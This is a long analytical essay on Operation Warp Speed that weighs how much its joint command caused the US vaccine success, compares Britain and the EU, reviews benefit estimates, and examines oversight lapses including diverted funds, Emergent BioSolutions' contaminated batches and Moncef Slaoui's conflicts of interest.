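The programme's two results probably have different causes. One is the date of the first authorization, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The other is the amount of vaccine Americans had in the months that followed.

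### Pfizer, Moderna and the four that came later

Pfizer's vaccine weakens the case for crediting the command or the advance money. Pfizer depended least on both, yet the FDA authorized its vaccine a week before Moderna's. A company could evidently reach authorization in December 2020 without American development money or close supervision.

Pfizer still had public help. The German government awarded its partner BioNTech up to €375 million in September 2020, and the American order of July 2020 guaranteed a buyer if the vaccine worked. Pfizer also built capacity at its own risk, but Ahuja and colleagues note that it was not enough to serve the world in 2021. Pfizer argued that earlier investment in its supply chain could have sped up the expansion. Advance money might therefore have led to more doses even from the company that needed it least. The evidence for this is weak, because Moderna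 took the money and also struggled to scale up.

Moderna, a small company that had never brought a product to market, needed government support more. The government added $472 million for its late-stage trials, according to *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, a 2023 memo by Robertson and Wu for the Federation of American Scientists. By October 2021, Moderna's contracts covered 500 million of the 1.2 billion doses of authorized vaccines that the government had ordered. Without public money, the country would probably still have had a vaccine in December, but far fewer doses.

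The other four companies took advance money and worked closely with the programme, as Moderna did, and their results varied widely.

| Vaccine | Technology | FDA emergency authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | Messenger RNA | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Never |
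| Sanofi | Protein | Never |

The dates follow the technology more closely than anything the programme did. A messenger RNA company can change the genetic sequence and keep most of its process, while a protein company has to get living cells to produce a new protein in bulk. Experience did not decide the order either, since Sanofi and its partner GSK, among the largest vaccine makers in the world, finished behind a company with no licensed product.

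AstraZeneca's case is less clear. Its vaccine worked well enough for British regulators to authorize it on 30 December 2020, but the company had setbacks in its trials, and by the spring the United States had enough of the other vaccines. Officials had backed six candidates because they expected some to fail, so these outcomes do not count against the programme's design. But they show that a company could have the command's full attention, advance money and priority ratings and still deliver a vaccine too late for the United States to need it.

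### What existed before May 2020

The companies built on a decade of publicly funded research, which D'Souza and colleagues call a precondition for the programme's speed. It covered three problems:

- Coronavirus biology. After the SARS and MERS outbreaks, scientists already knew that the spike protein was the part of the virus to aim at.
- Delivery. Messenger RNA breaks down quickly in the body, and researchers had learned to protect it inside droplets of fat.
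- Stabilization. The spike changes shape when it fuses with a cell. Researchers had found small changes that hold it in its earlier shape, the one that the most useful antibodies recognise.

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had also funded work on messenger RNA vaccines from 2011. Just before the pandemic, these vaccines were at about six or seven on the nine-step readiness scale.

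The order of events supports this explanation. Moderna had designed its vaccine and begun its first human trial two months before the administration announced Operation Warp Speed, so the programme could have affected only the late-stage trials, the factories and the deliveries.

The success of earlier crash programmes also appears to have depended on how ready the science was. During the Second World War an American commission developed the country's first licensed influenza vaccine in less than two years, using methods that scientists had worked on since the 1930s. D'Souza and colleagues contrast this effort with wartime programmes against anthrax and other less familiar germs, which failed because the underlying science was not ready.

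Research alone did not produce a vaccine, however. Despite years of work, regulators had not licensed a messenger RNA vaccine by 2019, because nobody had paid for the large trials. The pandemic gave funders a reason to pay for them, and it caused many thousands of infections, which allowed the trials to show whether a vaccine worked.

The virus also turned out to be a good target. Chinese and Russian vaccines were developed without help from any American command and went into wide use. By January 2021, Ahuja and colleagues counted only one heavily funded vaccine that had definitely failed. Australia had ordered 51 million doses of it from the University of Queensland, which abandoned it because recipients could test falsely positive for HIV. HIV has been a much harder target, and four decades of well-funded research have not produced a licensed vaccine against it.

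If the virus was easy to vaccinate against, a less well organised programme might also have succeeded, so the success is weaker evidence that the government's way of organising itself made the difference. But part of that ease came from the earlier research, so it is hard to separate the effect of the virus from the effect of the research.

### Treatments and tests

The government also tried to speed up treatments and tests in the same year and with the same FDA, but both efforts had weaker results than the vaccine effort.

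Operation Warp Speed also covered treatments. According to D'Souza and colleagues, the treatments team, like the vaccine team, had one scientific and one operational leader, backed several candidates and paid for manufacturing before trials ended. It had less money than the vaccine team, a less clearly defined set of candidates and looser management. NIH helped by testing several drugs against a single control group, so each drug needed fewer volunteers.

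The team favoured monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made versions of the proteins the immune system uses against a virus. They were fairly easy to manufacture, and doctors could use them for prevention as well as treatment. By November 2020 the FDA had authorized four treatments, including hydroxychloroquine, whose authorization it had withdrawn in June. The virus then mutated, and the antibodies worked less well.

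Cost also limited the use of antibodies. In one award, the government paid Regeneron $450 million for 70,000 to 300,000 doses, or roughly $1,500 to $6,400 a dose. A dose of vaccine cost less than $20. Even if the antibodies had been a complete success, they would have reached only a small part of the population.

Testing had started badly. By 17 March 2020 the United States had tested 125 people per million and South Korea more than 5,000, partly because the CDC's first test kits were contaminated. On 24 April Congress gave NIH $1.5 billion, according to NIH's *RADx Initiative*, and NIH used it for a programme called Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics, or RADx. Officials listed diagnostics as part of Operation Warp Speed, but NIH ran RADx itself, with an outside consortium, CIMIT, coordinating its main part. It had four parts:

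- RADx Tech, for new tests that people could use at home or in a clinic;
- RADx-ATP, for scaling up more advanced technologies;
- RADx-rad, for unconventional methods of testing and sequencing;
- RADx-UP, for community partnerships that would give more people access to tests.

D'Souza and colleagues describe how RADx chose its products. Anyone could apply, and promising applicants spent a week defending their technology before a panel, in what the organisers called a shark tank. Those who passed had about a month of validation. The remaining teams then received help with clinical studies, FDA applications and manufacturing. The process took as little as six months, according to NIH's *RADx Tech White Paper March 2024* (2024).

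RADx aimed to test 6 million Americans a day by December 2020. Between late 2020 and the end of 2021, it contributed to 32 emergency authorizations and put more than 840 million tests on the market. Testing 6 million people a day would have taken about 2.2 billion tests a year, so RADx supplied well under half of that, though ordinary laboratories were also testing. NIH later estimated that RADx Tech produced national capacity of more than 7.8 billion tests and test products over the whole pandemic, but much of it came after the worst shortages.

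The FDA was one cause of the delay. Before 2020 it had approved only one home test for a specific infection, an HIV test in 2012. Its reviewers considered the risk of a false result to the person taking the test, but gave little weight to the public benefit of infectious people knowing to stay home. In 2023 the test maker Lucira filed for bankruptcy within days of receiving authorization for a combined flu and COVID-19 home test, and partly blamed the long review. NIH and the FDA eventually set up a joint program to assess tests, which has led to 12 authorizations for over-the-counter products, according to NIH's *RADx Accomplishments Overview* (2024).

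These cases support the idea that a fast regulator matters, but its effect can't be separated from the effects of other differences. RADx had separate management and about a twelfth of the vaccine money, and it paid developers' costs without promising to buy their products. Treatments are a better test of the joint command because it managed them too. Their mixed record suggests that shared leadership could not make up for smaller budgets and harder science.

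### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union bought some of the same vaccines without an American-style command. Britain used a small Vaccine Taskforce under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who reported to the Prime Minister. The European Commission negotiated for 27 governments.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer's vaccine authorized | 2 December 2020 | 11 December 2020 | 21 December 2020 |
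| Public vaccination began | 8 December 2020 | 14 December 2020 | 27 December 2020 |
| Doses given per 100 people by late March 2021 | about 50 | about 45 | about 14 |

Britain, the United States and the European Union authorized Pfizer's vaccine within 19 days of each other, because their regulators were reviewing the same trial. How each government organized its buying had little effect on that date. It may have had more effect on supply, since the European Union was far behind the other two by March.

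Money is the most obvious difference. Ahuja and colleagues say the United States and Britain invested billions at risk while the European Union "invested conservatively", and D'Souza and colleagues describe the American terms as relatively generous. The totals are hard to compare because governments counted different things. The American programme cost about $18 billion by the usual count, or $54 a person. The European Commission's emergency fund was €2.7 billion, about €6 a person, mostly for down payments on vaccines, and member states paid for the doses separately. In December 2020 the British government expected to spend up to £11.7 billion, or about £175 a person, but that included the cost of vaccinating people in England.

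Exports explain part of the gap. European factories had sent about 77 million doses abroad by late March, more than the roughly 62 million that member states had given to their own people. American factories exported very little in those months. If the European Union had kept and used all the doses it exported, it would have reached about 31 doses per 100 people, still well below the American figure. By the end of July, the Union had overtaken the United States in doses given per head.

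The British result is the strongest evidence against the claim that the vaccine effort required a joint command of health officials and soldiers. Britain had done as well by March with a different structure. But its taskforce, like Operation Warp Speed, gave a few people money and the authority to commit it quickly, whereas the European Commission had to satisfy 27 governments. The comparison therefore leaves open the broader claim that a single decision-maker helps, and provides little support for any particular organisational structure.

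### What the benefit estimates measure

Supporters often quote two estimates as the value of Operation Warp Speed. Both measure something else.

The larger figure is the $390 billion benefit that Ahuja and colleagues calculated for the United States. They compared receiving 37.5 million courses of vaccine a month from 1 January 2021 with receiving the same number from 1 April. The benefit is therefore three months of avoided harm, at about $130 billion a month. It hardly depends on which companies supply the doses, so including AstraZeneca's in the calculation makes little difference.

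That monthly figure depends on how much harm the pandemic was doing. The economists assumed that better treatment and other measures would by then have halved that harm, and later thought this too optimistic. They also cite an estimate by Cutler and Summers that the pandemic was costing the country about $800 billion a month. If that figure is also halved, the three months would be worth $1.2 trillion.

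The $390 billion is an estimate of the value of having factories ready early. It includes Pfizer's factories, which the company built with its own money, so it overstates even what the government's at-risk spending achieved. The economists did not try to estimate the effect of the command, which is the same in the two schedules they compared.

The other figure, 140,000 lives saved, comes from *Vaccinations Against COVID-19 May Have Averted Up To 140,000 Deaths* by Gupta, Cantor and colleagues (2021). They used differences among the states in the pace of vaccination to estimate its effect on deaths, then removed that effect from their model. The model gave 569,193 deaths by 9 May 2021 with vaccination, within 2 percent of the reported count, and 708,586 without it, according to the researchers in The Conversation's *How many lives have coronavirus vaccines saved?*. They valued the difference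 at between $625 billion and $1.4 trillion, or about $4.5 million to $10 million a life.

The estimate of 140,000 lives saved compares what happened with a country that had no vaccine at all for five months. Without Operation Warp Speed, Americans would probably have had at least some of Pfizer's doses, so the programme does not deserve credit for all 140,000. States that vaccinated quickly may also have differed in other ways that affected deaths, and people without a vaccine might have been more careful. But the count stops in early May, and vaccines kept saving lives after that.

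Later studies covered longer periods. *Estimated Number of COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Prevented Among Vaccinated Persons* puts the deaths prevented by the end of September 2021 at 235,000, counting only the direct protection of vaccinated adults. *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* offers a more useful comparison for judging a programme built for speed. Its model gave about 241,000 more deaths by 30 June 2021 with no vaccination, and about 77,000 more if daily vaccinations had run at half their actual rate. The half-rate scenario is much closer to what a worse-run programme might have done, but the researchers chose one half as an illustration, and nobody knows how much slower the campaign would have been under HHS alone.

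### Whether the command caused the success

People often move from "it had a joint command and it succeeded" to "the command caused the success". Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Operation Warp Speed had a joint command.
2. Americans received vaccine much sooner, or in much larger amounts, than they otherwise would have.
3. The command did things that HHS alone would have done later or not at all.
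4. Those things account for most of the gain.
5. Therefore the command caused the success.

Operation Warp Speed had a joint command, though it had little control over Pfizer. Americans very probably gained from the programme as a whole. The gain was mainly in the supply of doses, as the comparison with Europe suggests, because Pfizer's trial would have finished at about the same time without the programme.

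There is decent evidence that the command did things HHS could not, chiefly in contracting, but it comes mostly from insiders, and HHS had made its first development awards without the command. D'Souza and colleagues add that the programme fell back into ordinary bureaucracy after Slaoui left in early 2021, and then struggled to produce vaccines against new variants. That fits the view that leadership mattered, but the fading sense of emergency could also explain it.

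The argument fails in claiming that the command accounts for most of the gain. Britain had as many doses per head without a similar command, and Pfizer reached authorization first with little help from the American one. Treatments had a similar command and did worse, and Sanofi's vaccine also did worse despite the command's support. According to D'Souza and colleagues, the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s for missile defences in space, also had an integrated command and a large budget. It cost about $63 billion in 2023 dollars and never put a working system into space.

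Robertson and Wu take a more favourable view, listing the programme's command structure, coordination and partnerships with industry among the causes of its success. They based their memo on discussions at a 2022 conference whose guests included the programme's former leaders, and they did not compare the programme with others that lacked those features. Even so, they recommend the model only where people agree on an urgent and specific goal and the basic research is already done.

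A smaller claim still stands, that the command saved some weeks in contracting and factory building during 2020. In a pandemic, that may be enough to justify one. At $130 billion a month, one week saved is worth about $30 billion, more than the usual estimate of the programme's entire cost. Any structure that bought the same vaccines would have incurred most of that cost, so the command itself was cheap. A government facing another pandemic could reasonably set one up without proof that it was the main cause of success last time. It would have less reason to expect the same result for a problem without the mature science and relatively easy vaccine target of 2020.

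### Does it vindicate industrial policy?

In industrial policy, a government steers investment towards chosen industries or companies because it thinks the market will not produce what the country needs. Operation Warp Speed fits this definition because officials chose six vaccines and paid for factories. In *Inside U.S. Industrial Policy and Operation Warp Speed, With David Adler* (2021), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called it "a perfect example" of what such policy can do. Adler had just published an essay that presented the programme as a new model for industrial policy.

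Critics, among them Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, deny that Operation Warp Speed proves the general case for industrial policy. They note that the first vaccine came from a private partnership between an American and a German company that had refused American development money. In their view the government acted mainly as a customer, buying a product for its own use that it could describe exactly and stop buying when it had enough. A government that subsidises steel or computer chips has to guess what other customers will want for many years, and the companies have a strong incentive to keep asking for more.

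People who want a new mission cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo but seldom mention the Strategic Defense Initiative. A government cannot judge how often such programmes work from the famous successes alone.

Defenders reply that the market would not have built enough capacity without help, because almost all the benefit of a company building faster goes to others. Pfizer is a poor example of the free market because it relied on publicly funded research and a guaranteed government order. The critics also leave out Moderna, which depended on advance public money and supplied much of the country's vaccine.

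Both sides are partly right, and they disagree mostly about how far to generalise. The programme is good evidence that a government can speed up a product when the science is mature, the need is urgent and private buyers would pay far less than the product is worth to society, but it is poor evidence for subsidies where those conditions are missing. The Institute for Progress's *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) similarly argues that the programme's success relied on a particular environment.

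D'Souza and colleagues, who broadly favour the model, apply these conditions to Alzheimer's disease and decide against a full mission. An effective drug would earn enormous sums without a guaranteed government buyer, and the disease does not spread from person to person. Much of the basic science is also unfinished. They would fund neglected lines of research and speed up trials, as the programme did, but leave out the emergency command.

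## What the programme cost in oversight

The joint command added little to the price of the vaccines, but the government relaxed some of its usual checks on federal programmes to move faster. Some of these checks weakened much more than others.

| Check | What it normally does | What happened under Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's control of money | Lawmakers decide what each sum is for and hear about changes | Weakened: HHS moved billions and gave Congress less detail from the summer of 2020 |
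| Procurement rules | Set standard terms, competition and approvals for purchases | Weakened for five of the six vaccine companies |
| Public disclosure | Lets anyone see who receives money, and on what terms | Weakened: the main database named a middleman |
| Audit | Outsiders examine spending and management | Held, but most findings came after officials had committed the money |
| Independent review | Experts outside the programme judge the product and the factory | Held for trial data and the release of doses, but did not stop payments to a faulty plant |

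### Prototypes by the hundred million

Federal agencies normally buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers competition, accounting and the government's rights in inventions. Other transaction agreements fall outside it, and an agency needs specific authority from Congress to sign one. Companies that rarely work for the government like these agreements because they can avoid setting up a special accounting system or giving up rights in their technology. But many of the taxpayer's usual protections then apply only if officials negotiate for them. Pfizer, for example, could sign without accepting march-in rights.

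DOD, HHS and the Department of Homeland Security committed at least $12.5 billion through these agreements in the first year of the pandemic, including $8.9 billion for vaccines, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021). The agreements made up 23 percent of the departments' COVID-19 contract spending, compared with 2 percent of their contract spending in the 2019 financial year.

HHS could use the agreements only for advanced research and development, so the vaccine production deals relied on DOD's wider authority. DOD can use such an agreement for production without a new competition only after the company has successfully completed a prototype project. DOD therefore treated the first production order from each of five companies as a prototype. When officials wanted another 200 million doses from Pfizer in December 2020, they had to buy them through ordinary contracts, for $4 billion,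 because Pfizer had not yet finished delivering the 100 million doses that counted as its prototype.

Prototype agreements above $500 million normally need written approval from an under secretary of defense, and DOD must notify Congress's defence committees at least 30 days in advance. Congress relaxed both rules in the CARES Act, giving up its chance to object before an award. The Army's senior procurement executive approved all five vaccine agreements, and DOD notified the committees within a week after each award.

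Urgency, more senior attention and the habit of starting work before settling all the terms probably saved more time in 2020 than the agreements did. The six vaccine awards that GAO timed took a median of 54 days from the request for proposals. In earlier samples, DOD's prototype agreements had taken a median of nearly ten months and its weapons contracts about nine, so the agreements were not especially quick in normal times. Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca all began work under unfinished agreements, which officials completed in December 2020. Moderna had an ordinary contract, signed in the same month as Janssen's agreement and two months before AstraZeneca's.

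### The missing names

Four of DOD's five vaccine agreements went through Advanced Technology International (ATI), a company that manages consortia of companies, universities and other bodies interested in one field. In 2016 the Army had signed a 20-year agreement worth up to $10 billion with a consortium that works on medical defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2020 the Army sent its requests to ATI, which passed them to members and checked that their proposals were complete. The government then chose the winners and set the amounts. The 2016 agreement already contained basic terms, which helped the government make the four vaccine awards and one for Regeneron's treatment in 45 days on average.

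Congress and the public could track these agreements only through the federal procurement database, which listed the middleman, ATI, instead of the companies doing the work. It showed ATI receiving $7.2 billion. Nearly all of that went to Pfizer, Sanofi, Novavax, Janssen and Regeneron, and ATI kept about 0.12 percent, or roughly $9 million, for its services. ATI's staff complained that the data made the firm appear to be keeping billions.

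HHS and DOD announced the awards, and ATI's websites listed some recipients. But a researcher who used the database to add up federal payments to Novavax would have missed $1.6 billion. HHS also wrongly recorded about $1.55 billion of its agreements as ordinary contracts, and NIH left out its $520 million because no rule required it to enter the money.

The texts were harder to get because journalists and campaigners had to request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials redacted passages before release to protect the companies' commercial information. A company has a good reason to hide its manufacturing process, but a weaker one to hide when taxpayers must pay or what rights the government keeps. GAO's auditors read the award documents, and in April 2021 GAO published the main terms on payment, termination and licensing for all six companies. Officials could probably have disclosed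 at least those terms when they signed.

GAO made 14 recommendations about the agreements, and the agencies accepted 11. DOD doubted that the database was worth changing. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021), it called the COVID-19 response "very unique" and thought the government unlikely to use such agreements in future emergencies. GAO disagreed. Since June 2022 the database has been able to record the consortium members doing the work, so their names should be visible next time. GAO reports that the officials who oversee the database saw no need for a marker identifying agreements made in a disaster, although ordinary contracts have had one since before the pandemic.

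The remaining dispute is about supervising the middlemen. A firm that distributes requests and handles proposals works close to decisions that only officials may make, so federal policy calls for extra supervision. DOD had not documented how it would manage that risk for any of the six ATI agreements that GAO examined. DOD revised its guidance in 2023 without addressing the risk, and in September 2025 it was still planning to do so. HHS had not changed its guidance by March 2025.

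### Money meant for masks and hospitals

Congress had directed almost $10 billion to the programme, and officials kept quoting that figure while the budget grew to as much as $18 billion. HHS took much of the difference from money Congress had provided for other purposes.

The largest transfer known at the time came in August 2020. HHS took $6 billion from the $16.7 billion set aside for the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, according to BloombergQuint's *Trump Administration Dips Into Protective Gear, CDC Funds to Fund Vaccine Push*. The money was meant for protective equipment, ventilators and testing supplies. HHS officials had said they could not spend about $1 billion of the stockpile's money, which would explain only a sixth of the transfer. The public learned of the transfer in September from a footnote on page 135 of a GAO report, which also found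 that shortages of protective equipment persisted.

The laws that provided the money allowed such transfers. Much of it sat in the Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund, an account that the HHS Secretary regularly uses for one-off emergencies. In December 2020 the Congressional Research Service (2020) estimated that up to roughly $30 billion in that account could go to vaccines. So officials were probably within the law, but Congress found it harder to follow what they did. Until July 2020 HHS gave lawmakers a breakdown of the programme's spending on vaccines, treatments and tests. Congressional aides told BloombergQuint that HHS then merged these into a single line for BARDA, and that requests for the detail went unanswered.

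HHS also took $700 million from the CDC, about twice the $340 million that the CDC made available to jurisdictions for the vaccination campaign before it began. A person familiar with the matter said much of the $700 million would probably have gone to state and local health authorities. If so, HHS paid for making vaccines partly with money that could have helped clinics give them. Still, $700 million was less than a tenth of the $8.4 billion that state officials wanted.

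The transfer that stayed hidden longest came from the Provider Relief Fund, which Congress had created for hospitals and other health care providers. In late summer 2020 Operation Warp Speed was running short of money, and officials used about $10 billion of the fund for its contracts. HHS could move pandemic money between accounts if it told Congress, but officials avoided the notice by spending directly from the relief fund, with approval from the department's top lawyer. The news site STAT revealed this in March 2021, as Kilander (2021) recounts in *Trump took $10bn from hospital funds to pay for Warp Speed*.

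Congress had provided the money to "prevent, prepare for, and respond to coronavirus", but the same sentence specifies reimbursing health care providers for expenses and lost revenue (Heisler 2022, *The Provider Relief Fund*). Officials could cite the first phrase to justify buying vaccines, but the second makes that argument strained. Lawyers outside the government told STAT that HHS probably had enough legal leeway to buy them, according to The Week's *The Trump administration reportedly quietly funded Operation Warp Speed*.

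Russell Vought, then head of the White House budget office, said the administration had made every notification the law required and that "we would do it again", because lives were at stake. Rosa DeLauro, who chaired the House spending committee, replied that the administration should have asked Congress for the money. Chip Kahn, who led a hospital association, said Congress had clearly meant the money for providers. Some of it had gone unclaimed that summer, when an $18 billion round of payments drew only enough eligible applicants to use about $5 billion.

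The Biden administration later did the same with almost $7 billion. According to Fierce Healthcare, HHS argued that this still counted as provider relief because providers received the vaccines and treatments free. Together the two administrations redirected nearly a tenth of the fund. In December 2020, Congress had tried to tighten its control by requiring HHS to pay providers at least 85 percent of the unspent balance in a further round. Heisler found that this round was paying out less than the law required.

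The original $10 billion and the Trump administration's three transfers total almost $27 billion, about 50% more than the usual estimate of the programme's cost. Some of the difference may be spending on treatments, but HHS declined to give BloombergQuint a full account in 2020.

### Emergent BioSolutions

The programme's worst failure happened at Emergent BioSolutions' Bayview plant in Baltimore. On 24 May 2020 HHS awarded the company $628 million through an order under an existing contract, rather than an other transaction agreement. About $542 million of this reserved factory space, and the rest paid for expansion. The government paid roughly $27 million a month for the space, whether or not it used it. Emergent would make the bulk ingredient for both the Johnson & Johnson and the AstraZeneca vaccines.

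Two House committees investigated in 2021 and 2022. Democrats led both, and their staff wrote the findings, which stress the Trump administration's part. But the evidence consists largely of inspection reports and the companies' own emails. The main account, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), and an earlier memo, *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), describe a series of warnings:

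- On 1 April 2020, before the award, BARDA found "substantial evidence" that the plant did not follow good manufacturing practice.
- Later that month FDA inspectors found untrained employees and poor separation between work areas.
- On 11 June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production.
- On 17 June Carlo de Notaristefani, Operation Warp Speed's lead manufacturing adviser, rated the risks from staffing and compliance as "significant".
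- In June and July a BARDA audit made three "critical" findings, including one on the control of microbes.

AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson audited the plant in June and also found weak controls against contamination. That month, the executive in charge of Emergent's manufacturing told a colleague that saying the quality group had room to improve was "a huge understatement". The two companies accepted Emergent's plans to fix the problems and signed contracts worth $174 million and $482 million in July. HHS added $30 million the same month, which it later cut to $20 million.

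Microbes ruined seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine in October and November. AstraZeneca's specialists blamed poor cleaning, among other causes. In December, contamination and equipment failure ruined about 30 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. On 11 February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured Emergent's plant, employees removed bright yellow tags from two containers of Johnson & Johnson vaccine that had a possible quality problem. They put the tags back that evening. An outside consultant wrote that the purpose was "to avoid drawing attention". KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* quotes Emergent's spokesman as saying the company was "forthcoming with the FDA".

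On 5 March Johnson & Johnson's own tests found a problem in one batch. The virus used in AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated it, most probably through waste leaving AstraZeneca's part of the plant. Emergent told HHS on 26 March, ten days after Johnson & Johnson had alerted Emergent. In April the government ended AstraZeneca production at the plant and halted Johnson & Johnson's until the summer.

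The losses continued after the restart, and in August 2022 the committees raised their count in *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

| What happened to vaccine made at Bayview | Doses |
|---|---|
| Lost to poor quality, late 2020 and early 2021 | 240 million |
| AstraZeneca doses that expired in quarantine | 60 million |
| Lost from batches made after August 2021 | 90 million |
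| Further batches made after August 2021, rejected in 2022 | 135 million |
| **Total lost** | **525 million** |
| Released by the FDA after testing | 180 million |

Roughly three-quarters of the plant's output was therefore wasted. The count includes batches that workers abandoned partway through, so many of these doses were never finished. Even so, the company and officials had disclosed a loss of only 85 million doses before the investigation, according to Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known*. Americans had enough vaccine from other plants by the spring of 2021, so the loss probably hurt poorer countries most.

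HHS had paid Emergent $330 million by November 2021, when it ended the contract and saved about $320 million by doing so. It ended the contract for the government's convenience rather than for default, to avoid a long legal fight, and did not ask for a refund because the FDA had released some of the vaccine. Emergent's finance chief had told investors in 2020 that reserving the space involved minimal costs, so much of what HHS paid was profit. In February 2021 the company's board awarded its chief executive a cash bonus of about $1.2 million.

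The committees also questioned the role of Robert Kadlec, the HHS Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, whose office includes BARDA. Emergent had paid Kadlec at least $360,000 for consulting from 2012 to 2015. His awards to the company as Assistant Secretary included a smallpox vaccine contract worth $2 billion over ten years, and in August 2020 he asked for a priority rating on its COVID-19 work. Slaoui's financial interests attracted more attention, but Kadlec was more closely connected to a contract that went wrong.

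Kadlec told the subcommittee that nobody had told him about the inspectors' findings before the May award, or about the audits that followed, and acknowledged that they were "kind of a big deal". His consulting had also ended five years before the award, and HHS already had a contract with the plant as a centre for advanced manufacturing. These facts make favouritism less likely, though they do not rule it out. But if his account is accurate, BARDA's findings did not reach the official in charge of BARDA, which is a separate and serious failure.

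Inspectors did their job at Bayview, and the last safeguard, testing batches before release, also worked. But payments were not linked to the inspections. The contract required Emergent to keep the plant ready to meet manufacturing standards, yet HHS began withholding money only after the contamination in March 2021. Peter Marks of the FDA said "Shame on us", admitting that the agency had assumed too much from Emergent's experience.

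### What the auditors could see

The CARES Act required GAO to monitor the whole pandemic response. In July 2020 the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis asked GAO to review Operation Warp Speed in particular, and GAO agreed four days later, according to a letter from the subcommittee to Azar. Auditors read the agreements and interviewed officials and companies while the programme was running. But July 2020 was also the month when agencies committed the most money through other transaction agreements, and GAO published its review of those agreements a year later.

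Auditors also had trouble judging the programme's management, partly because the master schedule lacked a valid critical path. When the partnership dissolved, HHS and DOD said they had met their milestones for handing the work over to HHS. But for five of the nine areas of work, the documents they gave GAO recorded a senior official's approval without showing what the milestones were or how staff had met them.

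The departments also planned a joint review of lessons learned, but intended to collect views only from the partnership's own staff, not from the vaccine companies. Two of the companies had complained to GAO about repeated requests for the same information. GAO recommended that the review include them. A review by insiders alone would probably miss faults that only a contractor could see.

### Would the checks have cost time?

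The case for loosening the checks rests on the cost of delay. At $130 billion a month, the pandemic cost about as much in two hours as the $330 million paid to Emergent. If skipping a rule brought vaccine forward by even a day, it could justify a great deal of wasted money. Defenders can add that Congress had relaxed several of the rules, and that auditors and committees eventually exposed the failures.

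That argument covers only checks that would have slowed the work. Full competition and standard accounting terms might have slowed it and put off some companies, although Moderna managed under an ordinary contract. The 30-day notice to Congress is less clearly such a check. Awards took a median of 54 days, so DOD could have sent most notices while it was still negotiating. An award made in 27 days, the fastest time, would have had to wait a few days.

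Other checks would have taken almost no time or money. An official could have typed Novavax's name into the database's description field, as GAO later suggested. HHS could have kept giving Congress the spending breakdown it was already producing. It could also have made the monthly fee at Bayview depend on passing inspection, without delaying production.

The best practical objection to keeping every check is that all these tasks would have fallen on a small purchasing staff already working long hours. That workload does not explain why Congress was not notified about the hospital money, since lawyers had time to approve a way to avoid the notice. Notifying Congress would have required a letter, and might have started a public argument, shortly before an election, over whether vaccines or hospitals needed the $10 billion more.

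## Industry insiders in charge: the conflict-of-interest problem

Members of Congress also worried about who was advising the officials spending the money. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, owned about $10 million of shares in GSK, where he had worked for three decades, and kept them when he took the job. On 31 July 2020 the programme announced an award of up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK for the vaccine they were developing together.

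That gave Slaoui a conflict of interest, because a private interest could have biased his decisions, whether or not it did. An adviser who owns shares in a company may recommend it because it has the best vaccine, or may judge it more harshly to avoid suspicion. Federal rules are largely preventive because money can influence people without their noticing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*. If the rules covered only proven bias, they would rarely apply, since outsiders can seldom show why an adviser preferred one company to another.

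### What the law forbids

The main rule, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a contract or other specific matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or a company on whose board the employee sits also count. Taking part includes giving advice, so an employee who advises on a contract can break the law even if someone else signs it.

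The ban covers current interests only. Robert Kadlec's consulting for Emergent, which had ended years earlier, would not have triggered it.

An employee who fully discloses an interest beforehand can get a waiver if the official responsible for the appointment finds in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the work. Temporary experts on formal advisory committees can get a more generous waiver, for which the official certifies that the government's need for the person outweighs the conflict.

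Such experts are usually special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. They generally file confidential disclosure reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure*.

| Status | Does section 208 apply? | Financial disclosure | Limit on the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular employee | Yes | Public for most senior officials | None in particular |
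| Special government employee | Yes | Usually confidential | 130 days a year |
| Contractor | No | Whatever the contract requires | May not perform "inherently governmental functions", such as awarding a contract |

### What Slaoui sold and what he kept

Slaoui left GSK in 2017 and joined Moderna's board. In April 2020, thirteen days after Moderna won a large federal award, the company gave him options on 18,270 more shares, according to KFF Health News' *How Pharma Money Colors Operation Warp Speed's Quest to Defeat COVID*. Slaoui said the government first offered him the Warp Speed job on 6 May and that the new options lapsed when he left the board. HHS declined to confirm the timeline.

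Slaoui already had 137,168 Moderna stock options when he was appointed. KFF Health News estimated that they were worth about $7 million on 14 May, the day before his appointment, and $9.1 million on 18 May, after Moderna announced good early trial results. HHS said he sold them on 20 May, when they would have fetched about $8 million. He promised to give cancer research any gain in their value since 14 May, which on these estimates was about $1 million. ProPublica's *Trump's Vaccine Czar Refuses to Give Up Stock in Drug Company* puts the sale at $12 million. Outsiders could not resolve the discrepancy because he sold after leaving Moderna's board and so did not have to report the sale to the securities regulator. HHS would not release documents confirming the sale.

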